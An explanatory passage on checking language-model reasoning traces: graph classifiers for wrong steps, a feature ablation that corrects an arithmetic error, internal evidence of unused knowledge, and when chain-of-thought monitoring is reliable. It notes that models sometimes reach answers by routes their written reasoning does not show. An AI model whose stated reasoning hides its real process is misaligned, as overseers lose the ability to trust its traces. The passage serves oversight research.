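The graph classifier beat every other method when the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of task. When they tested it on a different kind, it did worse than the best alternative in five of six cases and worse than guessing in two. Logic and arithmetic errors seem to leave different patterns, so a classifier needs labelled examples from the kind of task it will be used on.

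To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also had to flag 37% of the right ones in arithmetic and 80% in school mathematics. Recalculating is a better way to find out whether an arithmetic step is right.

The graph is more useful for finding the cause. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. A reader can see that it multiplied too early but not why. The graph for that step included an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. Zhao and colleagues reran the model up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 to get 21, multiplied by 7 and got the correct answer, 147.

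This shows that the feature helped to cause the mistake, which the text alone couldn't establish. It doesn't explain why the feature was so active at that point. The result is also only a demonstration, because suppressing multiplication leaves addition as the obvious alternative in this expression. The researchers corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They think the method takes too many resources for routine checking. They also ran it on a version of the model modified with transcoders, which may not behave exactly like the original.

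Internal evidence can also show that a model came close to the right answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a case in which a model submitted 3 although several of its later layers were still promoting the memorised correct answer, 4. An earlier layer had given a weaker signal than in a successful run, and the later layers did not change the result. Judging by the answer alone, the model seems not to know the fact. The internal evidence suggests that it failed to use what it already had, so more training on that fact would be the wrong fix.

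### Why traces are still worth reading

Much of this evidence comes from cases that researchers chose or constructed because the text was likely to mislead. The same studies contain evidence that traces are often informative. In Young's experiment, the reasoning contained words related to the hint in 88% of cases. Young also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which argues that reasoning can be useful to a reader even when it isn't a faithful account of the process.

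Changes of direction in a trace often correspond to real changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes detected large shifts in the answer the model favoured. If these behaviours were merely a learned style, they should also have been common in responses without such shifts.

Stated reasons can even help predict the failures of other models. In the cockpit study, researchers read the reasoning of four of the 12 models. Some mistaken reasons recurred in at least three of the four, mostly in four types of emergency. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most successful of the 12, was not among those four, but it succeeded in only 40% of runs on those emergencies, compared with 80% on control tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard. The mistaken reasons seem to reflect a misconception that stronger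 models share.

Traces should be most reliable on problems a model can't solve without writing out its working, because a cause that bypasses the text is then less likely to determine the answer. A small student project, *necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, supports this. It found that misleading cues almost never changed the answer in three families of models when the task required written reasoning. The contrast between easy recall and hard science questions in *Reasoning Theater* also supports this, as does the greater influence of written reasoning on some logic problems.

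However, a model's answer may not come from its written steps even when the problem requires them. The triangle problem required several steps of algebra, and Claude Opus 4.6 carried them out correctly, but it had also learned in training a way to reach an answer without them. A model may have memorised a problem that people find hard.

Correcting a step and rerunning the rest is the test for finding the responsible step, and it also shows how much the answer depends on the trace. If the model still submits 75 in most runs after someone corrects step 3 of the ticket trace, something other than that step is probably responsible, and the next places to look are the prompt, the model's training and its internal activity.
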